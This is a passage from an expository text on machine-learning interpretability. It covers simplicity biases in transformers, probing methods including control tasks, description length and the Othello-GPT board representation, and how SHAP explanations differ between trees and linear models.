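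The coding of the inputs matters even more. If they are 0s and 1s, a perceptron that outputs 0 on 001, 010 and 100 has no positive weights, so it cannot output 1 on 111. The majority function requires all four of these outputs, so its prior is zero. The prior therefore depends on the architecture, the distribution of weights and the coding of the inputs.

### How much of the prior survives training

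Redrawing weights until the network fits takes 1/p attempts on average, where p is the total prior probability of the functions that fit. The six rows take about seven attempts, but a large network and a large dataset would take far too many. Researchers instead start from one random draw and adjust the weights in small steps that reduce the error, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant.

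Sampling weights at random and training with SGD may nevertheless favour the same functions. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard (2020) estimated how often each would arrive at a given function, for a range of architectures and datasets. Which functions SGD found depended mainly on how likely random weights were to produce them, given that the weights fit the data. Settings such as the learning rate and batch size had smaller effects.

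How closely a trained network follows the prior at its starting point depends on the whole training procedure. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers from random weights of different scales. With plain SGD at a low learning rate, the classifiers fitted more than 99.5% of the training images at every scale, but accuracy on new images fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. With Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, accuracy varied by only 4.3 points across scales, and with a well-tuned SGD recipe the difference vanished. But the experiment varied only the scale of the weights, so it doesn't show whether a preference for simple functions that exists at every scale would also fade.

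*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the prior cannot by itself explain why networks generalise well. A bias towards simple functions is a property of the learning setup alone, but whether a function generalises depends on the data it is applied to. The bias therefore helps only when the true function is simple in the same sense.

### Transformers and LSTMs

In 2022, Bhattamishra and colleagues compared two architectures for processing sequences, the LSTM and the transformer. An LSTM, the older design, reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a memory. A transformer, the design behind current language models, processes all positions together. In a step called *attention*, each position takes a weighted average of information from the others.

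They drew weights uniformly between −10 and 10 and estimated each network's average sensitivity on 20-bit strings, divided by the string length. A Boolean function chosen uniformly at random would score about ½. Random LSTMs scored lower, and random transformers clustered near zero. With the smaller initial weights used in practice, both architectures had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower.

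The researchers trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels to see whether the difference would persist after training. Because such labels have no pattern, a network's behaviour on other strings reflects its bias. Both architectures became more sensitive during training, which suggests that networks fit what they can with insensitive functions before moving to more sensitive ones. Once both had fitted every label, the transformers were still much less sensitive than the LSTMs.

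A third experiment used parities of four bits hidden among 40. The network had to identify the right one of 91,390 possible parities from 30,000 labelled strings. Transformers succeeded, but LSTMs memorised the training set and did little better than chance on new strings. When the researchers reversed 10% of the training labels, transformers still reached perfect accuracy on clean test data. Their training accuracy settled near 90%, so they had learned the parity and had not memorised the false labels. However, LSTMs easily learned the parity of all 40 bits, and transformers did not.

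Bhattamishra and colleagues do not consider low sensitivity a direct explanation for transformers' success on sparse parities, and they leave open why LSTMs overfit. The difference between the architectures also did not fully carry over to text. On two film-review datasets, sensitivity again rose during training, but transformers did not consistently end up with less sensitive functions than LSTMs.

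### Why sensitive functions are hard for transformers

Transformers can compute parity with suitable weights, but those weights are hard to find in training. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) trace the problem to averaging. When attention spreads over n positions, flipping one bit changes the average by only about 1/n. Parity reverses whenever any bit flips, so a later step must amplify that tiny difference.

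*Layer normalisation* can provide the amplification. It divides the activations at a position by their standard deviation, which magnifies small differences when the standard deviation is close to zero. But a slight change to the weights moves the standard deviation away from zero, so the amplification collapses and the network stops computing parity.

For wide transformers with outputs of −1 and +1, Hahn and Rofin's main theorem gives a lower bound on the mean squared change in the output after a tiny random change to the weights. As the input length n grows, the change is at least the average sensitivity divided by n, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the network's width. For parity the ratio is n/n = 1, which is the mean squared error of a network that always outputs 0, halfway between the two answers. For majority the ratio falls like 1/√n, and for a single bit it is 1/n, so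 the theorem doesn't predict large output changes for either function when inputs are long.

Transformers that compute parity on long inputs are therefore isolated points among the possible weight settings. This suggests that training by small steps is unlikely to reach them, although the theorem describes only the error near a solution, not the path that training takes. Experiments by Hahn and Rofin support this inference. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, and the error around the solution became steadily steeper with length only for parity. The problem disappears if the network can write down the running parity after each bit, because each step then depends on only two bits. With this change, the error surface stayed shallow even at lengths around 300.

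### Why even the first bit fails on long inputs

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that "return the first bit" is not easy at every length, even though its average sensitivity is always 1, which suggests it should be. The paper counts *zero-sensitivity* inputs, those on which no single bit flip changes the output, instead of averaging sensitivity over all inputs. For majority, these include every string in which 0s or 1s lead comfortably. Parity has no such inputs, and neither does the first-bit function, since flipping the first bit always changes the answer.

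With probability 1, a transformer with L layers, width D and random weights has at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) zero-sensitivity inputs of length N once N is large enough. For four layers and a width of 65, that is N³. The weight settings that compute any function that always has fewer, such as the first bit, full parity or any sparse parity, have measure zero, just as a line has zero area.

The proof uses the same amplification. For any one long input, the weight settings that make layer normalisation divide by a very small number take up little volume, so a random transformer's answer usually stays the same whichever single bit is flipped. The probability of an exception falls fast enough with length that the sum over all lengths is finite. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a random transformer is then an exception at only finitely many lengths. This reflects a real bias rather than how common insensitive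 functions are, because a function drawn uniformly from all Boolean functions has a zero-sensitivity input only about 63% of the time.

The theorem is compatible with the experiments because it considers fixed weights as the input gets longer, and it guarantees failure only beyond some unknown length. The experiments found weights for inputs of a fixed length. Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformers learned sparse parities of 40 bits, and every transformer that Kövér and colleagues trained to return the first bit of a 100-bit string did so perfectly. At a fixed length, a network that computes the function with some margin still computes it after a small enough change to its weights, so the successful weight settings have positive volume, though that volume shrinks towards zero as the length grows.

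Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of a score, so a fixed score advantage gives a position a smaller share of attention as the string gets longer. If the first bit's score is 6 higher than every other position's, it receives 91% of the attention in a 40-bit string, but only 4% in a string of 10,000 bits. For the bit to keep its share, its advantage has to grow with the logarithm of the length. Hahn and Rofin note that a family of transformers whose scores grow in this way can represent sparse functions well, but it uses different weights for each length.

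At moderate lengths, there are also obstacles besides volume. Bhattamishra and colleagues could not get good results for parities of five bits among 100, where there are about 75 million candidates. This looks like a search problem, which the measure-zero theorem does not describe.

### Noise stability as the alternative measure

The first-bit result weakens the case for average sensitivity as the measure of what transformers favour. Haris and colleagues also object that it gives loose bounds on how many tokens matter, and that it is defined by flipping single bits, which has no exact counterpart when inputs are real numbers, as they are inside a language model. Noise stability extends directly to real-valued inputs, with Gaussian noise in place of random bits.

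Haris and colleagues rewarded transformers during training for giving similar outputs on an input and a noisy copy of it. On addition modulo 113, the network began to generalise after about 3,300 steps instead of 4,500, and on a collection of Wikipedia text it reached high validation accuracy in about 75% fewer steps. They compared this only with ordinary training, so a reward for low average sensitivity might have worked just as well.

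Noise stability does not explain the first-bit result either, as the table shows for long inputs of N bits.

| Function | Average sensitivity | Noise stability at ρ = 0.9 | Zero-sensitivity inputs | Share of weight settings that work at every length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 1 | 0.9 | none | zero |
| Majority | grows like √N | about 0.71 | nearly all | positive (conjectured) |
| Parity | N | close to 0 | none | zero |

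Both older measures rank the first bit as simpler than majority, while the count of zero-sensitivity inputs ranks majority as simpler. Kövér and colleagues base their conjecture about majority on experiments in which transformers learned it reliably. Noise stability is probably the better guide to trained language models on inputs of realistic length, because Haris and colleagues measured it directly on such models. The zero-sensitivity count is a better guide to what fails when inputs are much longer than those a network was trained on.

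### When the inputs are noisy

Transformers coped with false labels, but they coped less well with errors in the inputs. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) computed each label from a clean bit string, then flipped each bit with probability p before training. They tested whether the network would recover the rule for clean strings.

The AND of two bits shows the difficulty. Suppose p is 0.3 and both recorded bits are 1. Each was really 1 with probability 0.7, so both were really 1 with probability 0.49, and 0 is the better guess for their AND. The best rule for noisy inputs is therefore to always answer 0, which is right 75% of the time, while applying AND to the noisy bits is right 74.5% of the time. The data barely distinguish the two rules, so a learner that favours insensitive functions will choose the constant, which is wrong on a quarter of clean inputs.

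For parities, and for majorities of an odd number of bits, the best rule on noisy inputs is the original function. Transformers learned sparse versions of both more reliably than LSTMs did. But when Peters and colleagues drew 3,200 random functions of five to eight relevant bits, the best rule on noisy inputs was typically less sensitive than the original function. On these functions, transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings but usually failed on clean ones.

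This could happen without any simplicity bias, since the simpler rule often fits the noisy data better. The researchers therefore constructed a target function with a much less sensitive alternative that scored almost equally well on noisy data. Transformers converged on the alternative. They could find the target when the researchers added a reward for sensitivity to the training objective, but only if the reward had the right strength.

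Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained transformers and plain feedforward networks on parities with some false labels. The transformers handled noise better, while the feedforward networks did better on complex parities and kept improving with more data. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. Still, the results suggest that analysts should not assume all neural networks share one simplicity bias.

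### When explainer and target share a bias

These results give analysts a reason to trust simple explanations of transformers. When several explanations fit a network's recorded outputs equally well, the appropriate prior for each is how often networks of that kind compute the function it describes. If trained transformers mostly compute insensitive functions, then preferring an insensitive explanation is sound.

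Average sensitivity also limits how much a low-degree explainer can miss. The squared coefficients on parities of k or more bits total at most the average sensitivity divided by k. For example, if a target with outputs −1 and +1 has an average sensitivity of 1, parities of fewer than ten bits account for at least 90% of the sum of its squared coefficients.

An explainer has to be simple in the same sense as the target. A parity of four bits among 40 has low enough sensitivity for a transformer to learn, but linear explainers and greedily grown trees fail on it, as they do on XOR. An analyst therefore cannot defend either explainer by arguing that neural networks generally prefer simple functions.

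Where the explainer's and target's biases do match, their agreement is weaker evidence that they work the same way. An analyst might fit a small model to a network's training data, find that the two agree on new inputs, and conclude that the network works the way the small model does. The agreement supports this conclusion only if it would be less likely were the conclusion false. But two learners that both default to insensitive functions will often agree however the network works inside. If the probability of agreement is 0.95 when the conclusion is true and 0.90 when it is false, observing agreement multiplies the odds of the conclusion by only about 1.06.

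Whatever causes a surrogate to agree with its target, the agreement supports predictions about the kind of input tested, because a surrogate that matches the target on a fair sample will match it on most other inputs from the same source. Agreement does not by itself support claims about the network's mechanism or about unusual inputs, and it can be badly misleading about the data. A transformer trained on the noisy AND data may well output 0 every time. A simple explainer would describe this behavior correctly, but an analyst who took the description as a finding about the data would wrongly conclude that neither bit matters.

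*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) finds that simple features tend to account for more of the variance in a network's activations than complex ones. *Representation biases* (2025) gives two reasons. One is that networks tend to learn simple features earlier, and features learned earlier take up more of the variance. The other is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature through many different patterns of activity, which spreads the feature's variance over more dimensions. Analysts who look for the largest sources of variance in a network will therefore find mainly the simple features, even if the network also relies on complex ones.

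The most misleading target is probably one that is mostly simple. If a network computes full parity, a linear explainer fails completely and the analyst knows to try something else. But if single bits account for 95% of the variance in a network's output and a parity of ten bits accounts for the other 5%, a linear explainer captures 95%, which most analysts would consider a success. The remaining 5% must be part of what the network computes if the network always gives the same output for the same input, because such a network has no noise. But analysts who search that 5% for patterns involving nine or fewer bits will find nothing, because a parity of ten bits is uncorrelated with every function of fewer bits. They might then reasonably dismiss it as noise.

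## Probes: what a representation seems to encode depends on the classifier

An analyst can also look for a property inside a network, rather than fitting an explainer to its outputs. To test whether a language model represents parts of speech, the analyst takes sentences in which linguists have tagged every word as a noun, a verb and so on. The analyst runs them through the model without changing its weights and saves the activations at one layer, which give a vector of perhaps a thousand numbers for each word. The analyst then trains a classifier, called a probe, to predict the tag from the vector, and tests it on new sentences. If the probe is accurate, analysts usually conclude that the layer encodes parts of speech.

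The analyst also has to choose the probe's model class. A *linear probe* computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries for each tag and picks the tag with the highest sum. A *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) probe is a small neural network that computes a hidden layer of weighted sums, replaces the negative ones with zero, and applies a linear probe to the results. This lets it combine entries in ways that no weighted sum can.

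### Strong probes and weak probes

Suppose a layer stores two bits, x₁ and x₂, as separate entries, each coded as −1 or +1, and an analyst probes for their parity, x₁x₂, which is +1 when the bits agree and −1 when they differ. A linear probe fails because no linear classifier can solve XOR, but an MLP probe with two hidden units is always right, since x₁x₂ equals max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂) − 1. An analyst using the linear probe would conclude that the layer does not encode parity, while one using the MLP would conclude that it does. But the MLP would be just as accurate if the layer merely copied the input and the network never compared the two bits.

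Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from a lossless representation (one from which the input can be recovered). *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) proves a related theorem about the language model BERT. BERT's vectors for a sentence cannot contain more information about its syntax than the sentence does, and if different sentences always get different vectors, the vectors contain exactly as much. An ideal probe would therefore measure the information in the sentence and be equally accurate on every lossless representation.

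Restricting the probe avoids this problem, but a restricted probe misses whatever the network stores in a form the probe can't detect. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) recounts the objection that training rarely rewards a network for making properties linearly separable, so there is little reason to expect them to be.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring how much a probe can learn by itself. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, in proportion to the tags' real frequencies, and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. "River" might count as a verb wherever it appears. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed on this *control task* only by identifying which word a vector came from and memorizing that word's tag. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy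 on the control task.

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs. The linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The MLP's extra flexibility added 0.1 points on real tags and 21.6 on random ones. The linear probe's 71.2% on random tags is also surprisingly high, but with about 1,000 entries per vector and 45 tags, it has some 46,000 weights in which to store associations, compared with over a million for the MLP.

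Dropout, the common remedy for an overly flexible probe, switches off random units during training, but it did not consistently raise the selectivity of MLP probes. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units worked much better. The smaller MLP reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 80.6% on random ones.

The two kinds of probe also made different errors. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLP often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe more often gave the correct singular tag. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP picked up signs of plurality and signs of a proper noun separately and combined them. If so, the combination came from the probe rather than from ELMo. But the MLP was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment", so its additional flexibility did help in some cases.

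The disadvantage of a restricted probe is clearer on a harder task, finding the word on which each word depends grammatically. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0%, and the MLP scored 92.3%. Hewitt and Liang infer that a bilinear function cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax. But the MLP also scored 93.0% on the matching control task, where each distinct word followed one fixed rule, attaching to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. Its advantage on real syntax could therefore come from ELMo, from the probe, or from both.

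Selectivity can also change which layer seems to encode a property better. Earlier studies had found that probes predict parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, and Hewitt and Liang found the same, with linear probes scoring 97.2% and 96.6%. But selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). They attribute this to the first layer being closer to the input, which makes it easier for a probe to identify the word and use that as a shortcut. Pimentel and colleagues found that word identity alone predicts most tags in English, since looking up each word's tag in a dictionary built from the training data gives 86% accuracy.

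### Whether the control isolates the probe

Control tasks are supposed to measure the probe alone, since no network could have learned random tags in advance. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this assumption on GPT-2 by replacing its weights with random ones. Accuracy on the control task fell from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear probe and from 69.6% to 45.7% for an MLP. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation too, presumably because words are easier to identify from some vectors than from others.

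They also tried prompting, in which a trained prefix in front of the input makes GPT-2 itself predict the tag as its next word, with no added classifier. Prompting had the worst selectivity of the three methods, scoring 94.3% on real tags and 74.5% on random ones. But when GPT-2's weights were random, it scored only 13.1% on real tags, barely more than the 12.6% from always choosing the most common tag. The linear probe scored 38.8% and the MLP 47.9%, so by this test prompting learned the least on its own. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) concluded that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent controls, yet here the two controls rank the methods in opposite orders.

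The objection weakens some uses of control tasks more than others. The comparison between 71.2% and 92.8% is still sound because both probes read the same layer of ELMo and only the probe changed. The comparison between ELMo's layers is weaker. It uses the same probe for each layer, so the difference in control accuracy must come from the layers, and it shows that words are easier to identify from the first layer. Selectivity subtracts control accuracy, which counts this against the first layer's representation of parts of speech, but the subtraction doesn't establish whether it should count.

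### Counting the cost of the probe

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it is. Imagine that Alice has the vectors and their tags, and Bob has only the vectors. How many bits must Alice send for Bob to recover the tags? Without a model, each of the 950,028 words in the training data takes log₂ 45 bits, or about 5.2 million bits altogether. With a probe that assigns probability p to the correct tag, a word takes only −log₂ p bits, but Bob also needs the probe. The *description length* is the total:

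description length = bits to describe the probe + sum over words of −log₂ p(correct tag)

A *variational code* counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution over weights, and a weight takes more bits the further the data push it from the prior and the more precisely it has to be set. With an *online code*, Alice sends the tags in batches and never sends the weights. She sends the first 0.1% of the tags without a model, she and Bob train the same probe on them, and she uses that probe to compress the next batch. They repeat this with larger and larger batches, so a probe that learns from few examples gives a short code.

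Voita and Titov applied both codes to ELMo, using an MLP probe with two hidden layers. On the layer below the two contextual ones, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). But the variational code needed 267,000 bits for the random tags and 163,000 for the real ones. The higher accuracy on random tags required a much more complex probe. Across ten probe settings on this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was lower for the real tags in all ten.

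Description length also ranks ELMo's two contextual layers differently from selectivity, as the table shows. Codelengths are in thousands of bits, and lower is better.

| Measure | First layer | Second layer | Better layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-probe accuracy | 97.2% | 96.6% | First |
| Linear-probe selectivity | 26.0 | 31.4 | Second |
| Variational code, real tags | 85 | 103 | First |
| Online code, real tags | 96 | 115 | First |
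| Variational code, random minus real tags | 385 | 509 | Second |

The last row applies the idea of selectivity to codelengths, and the second layer again scores better. So the disagreement comes from subtracting the control task, which penalises a layer for making words easy to identify, and not from counting bits instead of correct answers.

Pimentel and colleagues object that description length depends on the prior, and that an analyst can always choose a prior that makes a favoured probe look simple. They propose reporting the trade-off between accuracy and complexity instead. They train many probes on each representation, plot accuracy against complexity, and keep the probes that no other probe beats on both. These probes form the *Pareto frontier*, and they use the area beneath it to summarise the representation.

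Their experiments show why neither accuracy nor simplicity is enough alone. An analyst who considers only accuracy ends up measuring the information in the sentence itself. Simplicity alone favors a *one-hot* representation, which has a separate entry for every word in the vocabulary and encodes only the word's identity. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot vectors and fastText, which gives each word a single vector whatever its context, beat BERT on part-of-speech tagging at every level of complexity. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the task being too easy. When they trained probes to recover a sentence's whole grammatical tree, the area in English was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but fastText was slightly ahead in Marathi.

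The frontier still depends on how the analyst measures complexity. In some experiments, Pimentel and colleagues limited the rank of a linear probe's weight matrix, which excludes probes above that rank. In others, they penalised the sum of the matrix's singular values, which discourages some probes without excluding them. They also measured complexity by how well a probe could memorise shuffled labels. They note that these choices affect how much linguistic structure a researcher will find.

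In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) use the data to choose the probe. They treat a representation and a probe as one model and compute its *evidence*, the marginal likelihood from the six-row example, here with a prior over the probe's weights. For each representation, they report the highest evidence that any candidate probe achieves, so a representation suited to an MLP does not score lower merely because the analyst picked a linear probe. The negative logarithm of a probabilistic model's evidence is a description length, so this method is close to Voita and Titov's. The main difference is that it selects the best probe separately for each representation.

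Across 28 tasks, random vectors never beat those from a trained model. For tasks about single words or pairs of words, the best probe for an informative representation was usually an MLP, which contradicts the assumption that a linear probe is always the cautious choice. Linear probes also overfitted when Immer and colleagues penalised their weights too little. For two tasks about whole sentences, linear probes had the highest evidence, but probably because the vectors contained so little relevant information that guessing the most common answer was the best strategy. These results still depend on the analyst's choices, because the evidence can be used to compare only the priors that the analyst included. Immer and colleagues used linear probes and MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 100 units, so they could not have discovered whether a very different kind of probe suits BERT better.

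Each of these methods improves on accuracy alone, and an analyst who states the prior or the measure of complexity lets readers dispute that choice. But all these methods take the labels as given, and the most instructive probing dispute so far was about the labels.

### The Othello board

Othello is played by two players, Black and White, on a board of 64 squares. Placing a disc flips every line of opposing discs trapped between it and another disc of its own colour, so one move can change squares far away. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the network learned to predict a legal next move without being told anything about the rules or the board.

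After training, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation does not explain this, because a copy trained without any game that opened on the square C5 still had an error rate of only 0.02%. The researchers therefore looked for a representation of the board in the activations, and trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty.

Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% for a network with random weights. MLP probes were wrong on as few as 1.7% of squares, but on more than 25% for the random network. Li and colleagues then tested whether Othello-GPT used the board that the MLP probes had found. They adjusted the activations until the probe classified one square as having a different disc, let the network continue, and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on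 the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. They concluded that the network represents the board, and that the representation seems to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, found a simpler description after examining individual neurons. One neuron responded on odd moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even moves when the colours were the other way round. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, who usually alternate, so the neuron was tracking whether a disc belonged to the player about to move. Nanda relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty" from that player's point of view, and linear probes worked. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations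 in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, compared the probes on the same network:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| MLP | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Parity explains the first two rows. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m and t agree, so the product m·t gives its colour, which makes colour an XOR of m and t. If the network has one direction for m and another for t, a linear probe can recover either but not their product. About 53% of squares in the data are empty, so a linear probe that identified every empty square and assigned colours to the rest at random would score about 76%, close to what the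 linear probes achieved. An MLP probe can compute the product, and Nanda speculates that Li and colleagues' probe did this.

The explanation can be tested by using only odd moves, which fixes t, so the colour is simply m. Nanda found that a linear probe for black and white is nearly perfect on odd moves alone, and works reasonably well on even moves if one reverses its answers.

Neither precaution Li and colleagues took would have revealed the problem. Probing a random network correctly showed that the MLP probe was not computing the board from scratch, and the intervention correctly showed that the information affected the network's moves. But both tests used the labels black and white, so neither could show that the nonlinearity came from translating the network's variables into the researchers'. Selectivity would not have helped either, since it compares the real labels with random ones,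 not with better ones.

### Labels as part of the model class

A probe explains activations in terms of a *label vocabulary*, the categories the analyst asks it to predict. Choosing the vocabulary restricts the possible explanations, just as choosing a linear probe over an MLP does. No linear probe for absolute colours (black and white) describes Othello-GPT's board well. The analyst can fix this by allowing MLP probes or by changing the vocabulary, and each fix supports a different claim about how the network stores the board. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model, because black and white seem like natural categories for a person watching the game but not for a network that plays both sides.

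They also give the example of a network that models gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. An analyst who probes for distance would call the representation nonlinear, while one who probes for squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law, would call it linear. The neuron itself doesn't settle which description is right. This is the same dependence on coordinates that made "bit 1" and "majority" trade places when two rows swapped labels.

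An analyst who is free to change the labels can also more easily find a linear representation that doesn't matter. Three bits can represent eight situations, and a linear probe can reproduce 104 of the 256 ways to divide those situations into two categories. An analyst who can invent categories after seeing the activations can always find one that is linearly readable, so the claim that a network represents something linearly is nearly empty. Justifying a particular set of categories requires evidence beyond the probe's accuracy.

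Other evidence also supports the "mine" and "yours" encoding. The rules of Othello treat the players alike, so a network that uses relative colours can apply the same computations on every move. Nanda and colleagues found that some of Othello-GPT's attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. They also repeated the intervention by adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations. This gave 0.10 errors per board, about the same as the 0.12 from the earlier, more elaborate method. When they erased discs instead of flipping them, adding the direction for "empty" gave 0.02 errors per board, compared with 0.11 for the earlier method.

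The evidence does not show that this vocabulary is complete. The same researchers could linearly decode which discs had just flipped, and changing that information also altered the predicted moves. In the second half of the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board correctly. It may therefore use a shortcut when few squares are empty. Even an accurate probe for the board would not reveal such a shortcut.

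Later studies support the central finding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that Othello models encode the board linearly, and that altering this encoding at certain layers changes the predicted moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy without supervision. This makes it less likely that the board is an artifact of the labels used to train a probe, although researchers still chose to look for a board.

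### When the data contain two labels at once

A probe can also mislead because of the examples the analyst gives it. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied claims that language models represent different kinds of reasoning separately. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 tasks from each of three collections. The first tests deduction, which is applying rules to reach a necessary conclusion. The second contains science questions, which they used for induction, or generalising from examples. The third tests abduction, which is looking for the best explanation of some observations. A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

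But the deductive tasks all came from one collection, the inductive tasks from another, and the abductive tasks from a third. The collections differ in subject and wording, and the abductive tasks offer two answers instead of four. A probe that detected only which collection a task came from would get the same score, so the result cannot show that the model distinguishes kinds of reasoning.

Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove task format from the activations. They fitted a regression to predict each activation vector from the collection, the number of answer options and the response length, and subtracted the prediction. A new probe on what remained scored about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They conclude that format accounts for the entire separation.

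This conclusion goes further than the test allows. Each collection corresponds to one kind of reasoning, so removing the differences between collections also removes the differences between kinds of reasoning. The regression subtracts roughly the average vector of each collection, which leaves all three with nearly the same average. A linear probe trained in the usual way would then fall to chance even if the model did represent kinds of reasoning in separate directions. The researchers acknowledge that the regression may remove genuine signal, and they leave for later work a version that removes only the number of options and the response length. When they kept only the two collections with four options, the probe remained nearly perfect, so the number of options cannot fully explain its accuracy.

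The study also offers evidence from the model's behaviour. Matching the model's written reasoning to descriptions of the three kinds gave the intended kind 42.5% of the time. This relationship is weak but, with hundreds of tasks, probably not due to chance. Pushing the activations from one kind of reasoning towards another corrected 40.0% of the model's wrong answers, compared with 31.7% for random directions, but this experiment used at most 15 tasks and could not have detected a moderate effect. The study gives good reason to reject the original inference from 100% accuracy, but it leaves open whether Qwen3-14B represents kinds of reasoning differently.

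A confound in the data needs a different fix from a bias in the probe. In the reasoning study, two labels coincide on every example, just as "bit 1" and "majority" coincide on the six recorded rows. Changing the probe cannot separate them, and a highly selective linear probe would be misled as easily as an MLP. The analyst needs examples where the labels differ, such as deductive and abductive tasks with the same format and subject matter. In the original Othello study, the examples distinguished "black" from "mine", and the answer changed with the model class and the vocabulary. More games of the same kind would have left the linear probe at about 75% accuracy.

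In the Othello data, what a linear probe finds depends on which moves the analyst includes. On odd moves alone, "black" and "mine" are the same label, so the probe predicts both almost perfectly, and an analyst could easily conclude that the network stores absolute colours. On even moves, the two labels disagree on every occupied square, and when the analyst includes these moves too, a linear probe can read only "mine".

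## Linear models, trees and additive models: different reasons for the same prediction

Probes describe the inside of a network, but lenders, hospitals and courts more often need to explain one prediction about one person. They usually do this by listing the person's features with a number beside each. The data are typically a table with one row per person. Models from several classes often predict the outcome about equally well from such data, but the analyst's choice of model determines the reasons given for a prediction.

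### SHAP values

The most common source of such numbers is SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced. It adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Start from the model's average output and reveal the person's features one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in the expected output when it is revealed. The size of the change can depend on which features are already known, so SHAP averages over every possible order:

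SHAP value of feature i = average over all orders of [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of features revealed before i, and v(S) is the model's expected output when the features in S have the person's values and the rest vary.

Suppose a lender approves applicants who have both a job and a clean credit record. Half of applicants have a job, half have a clean record, and the two are independent. A decision tree with two splits computes this rule, with output 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, so its average output is 0.25. Now take an applicant with a job and a bad record, whom the tree rejects. If we reveal the job first, the expected output rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and revealing the record then lowers it to 0. If we reveal the record first, the expected output falls to 0, and revealing the job changes nothing. The job's SHAP value is the average of +0.25 and 0, or +0.125. The record's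 is the average of −0.5 and −0.25, or −0.375.

A linear model can make the same decisions by scoring each person as −0.25 + 0.5 × job + 0.5 × record and approving anyone who scores above 0.5. Because the terms add, revealing the job changes the expected score by the same amount whatever else is known. For any linear model, this amount is the feature's weight times the difference between the person's value and the average value. Here it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.25, for everyone with a job.

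| Applicant | Decision of both models | Tree: job | Tree: record | Linear: job | Linear: record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job and clean record | approve | +0.375 | +0.375 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Job only | reject | +0.125 | −0.375 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Clean record only | reject | −0.375 | +0.125 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Neither | reject | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

A job is worth three times as much to an applicant with a clean record as to one without in the tree's columns, but it is worth the same to both in the linear model's columns. An applicant with only a job would learn from the tree that the record mattered three times as much as the job, and from the linear model that the two mattered equally.

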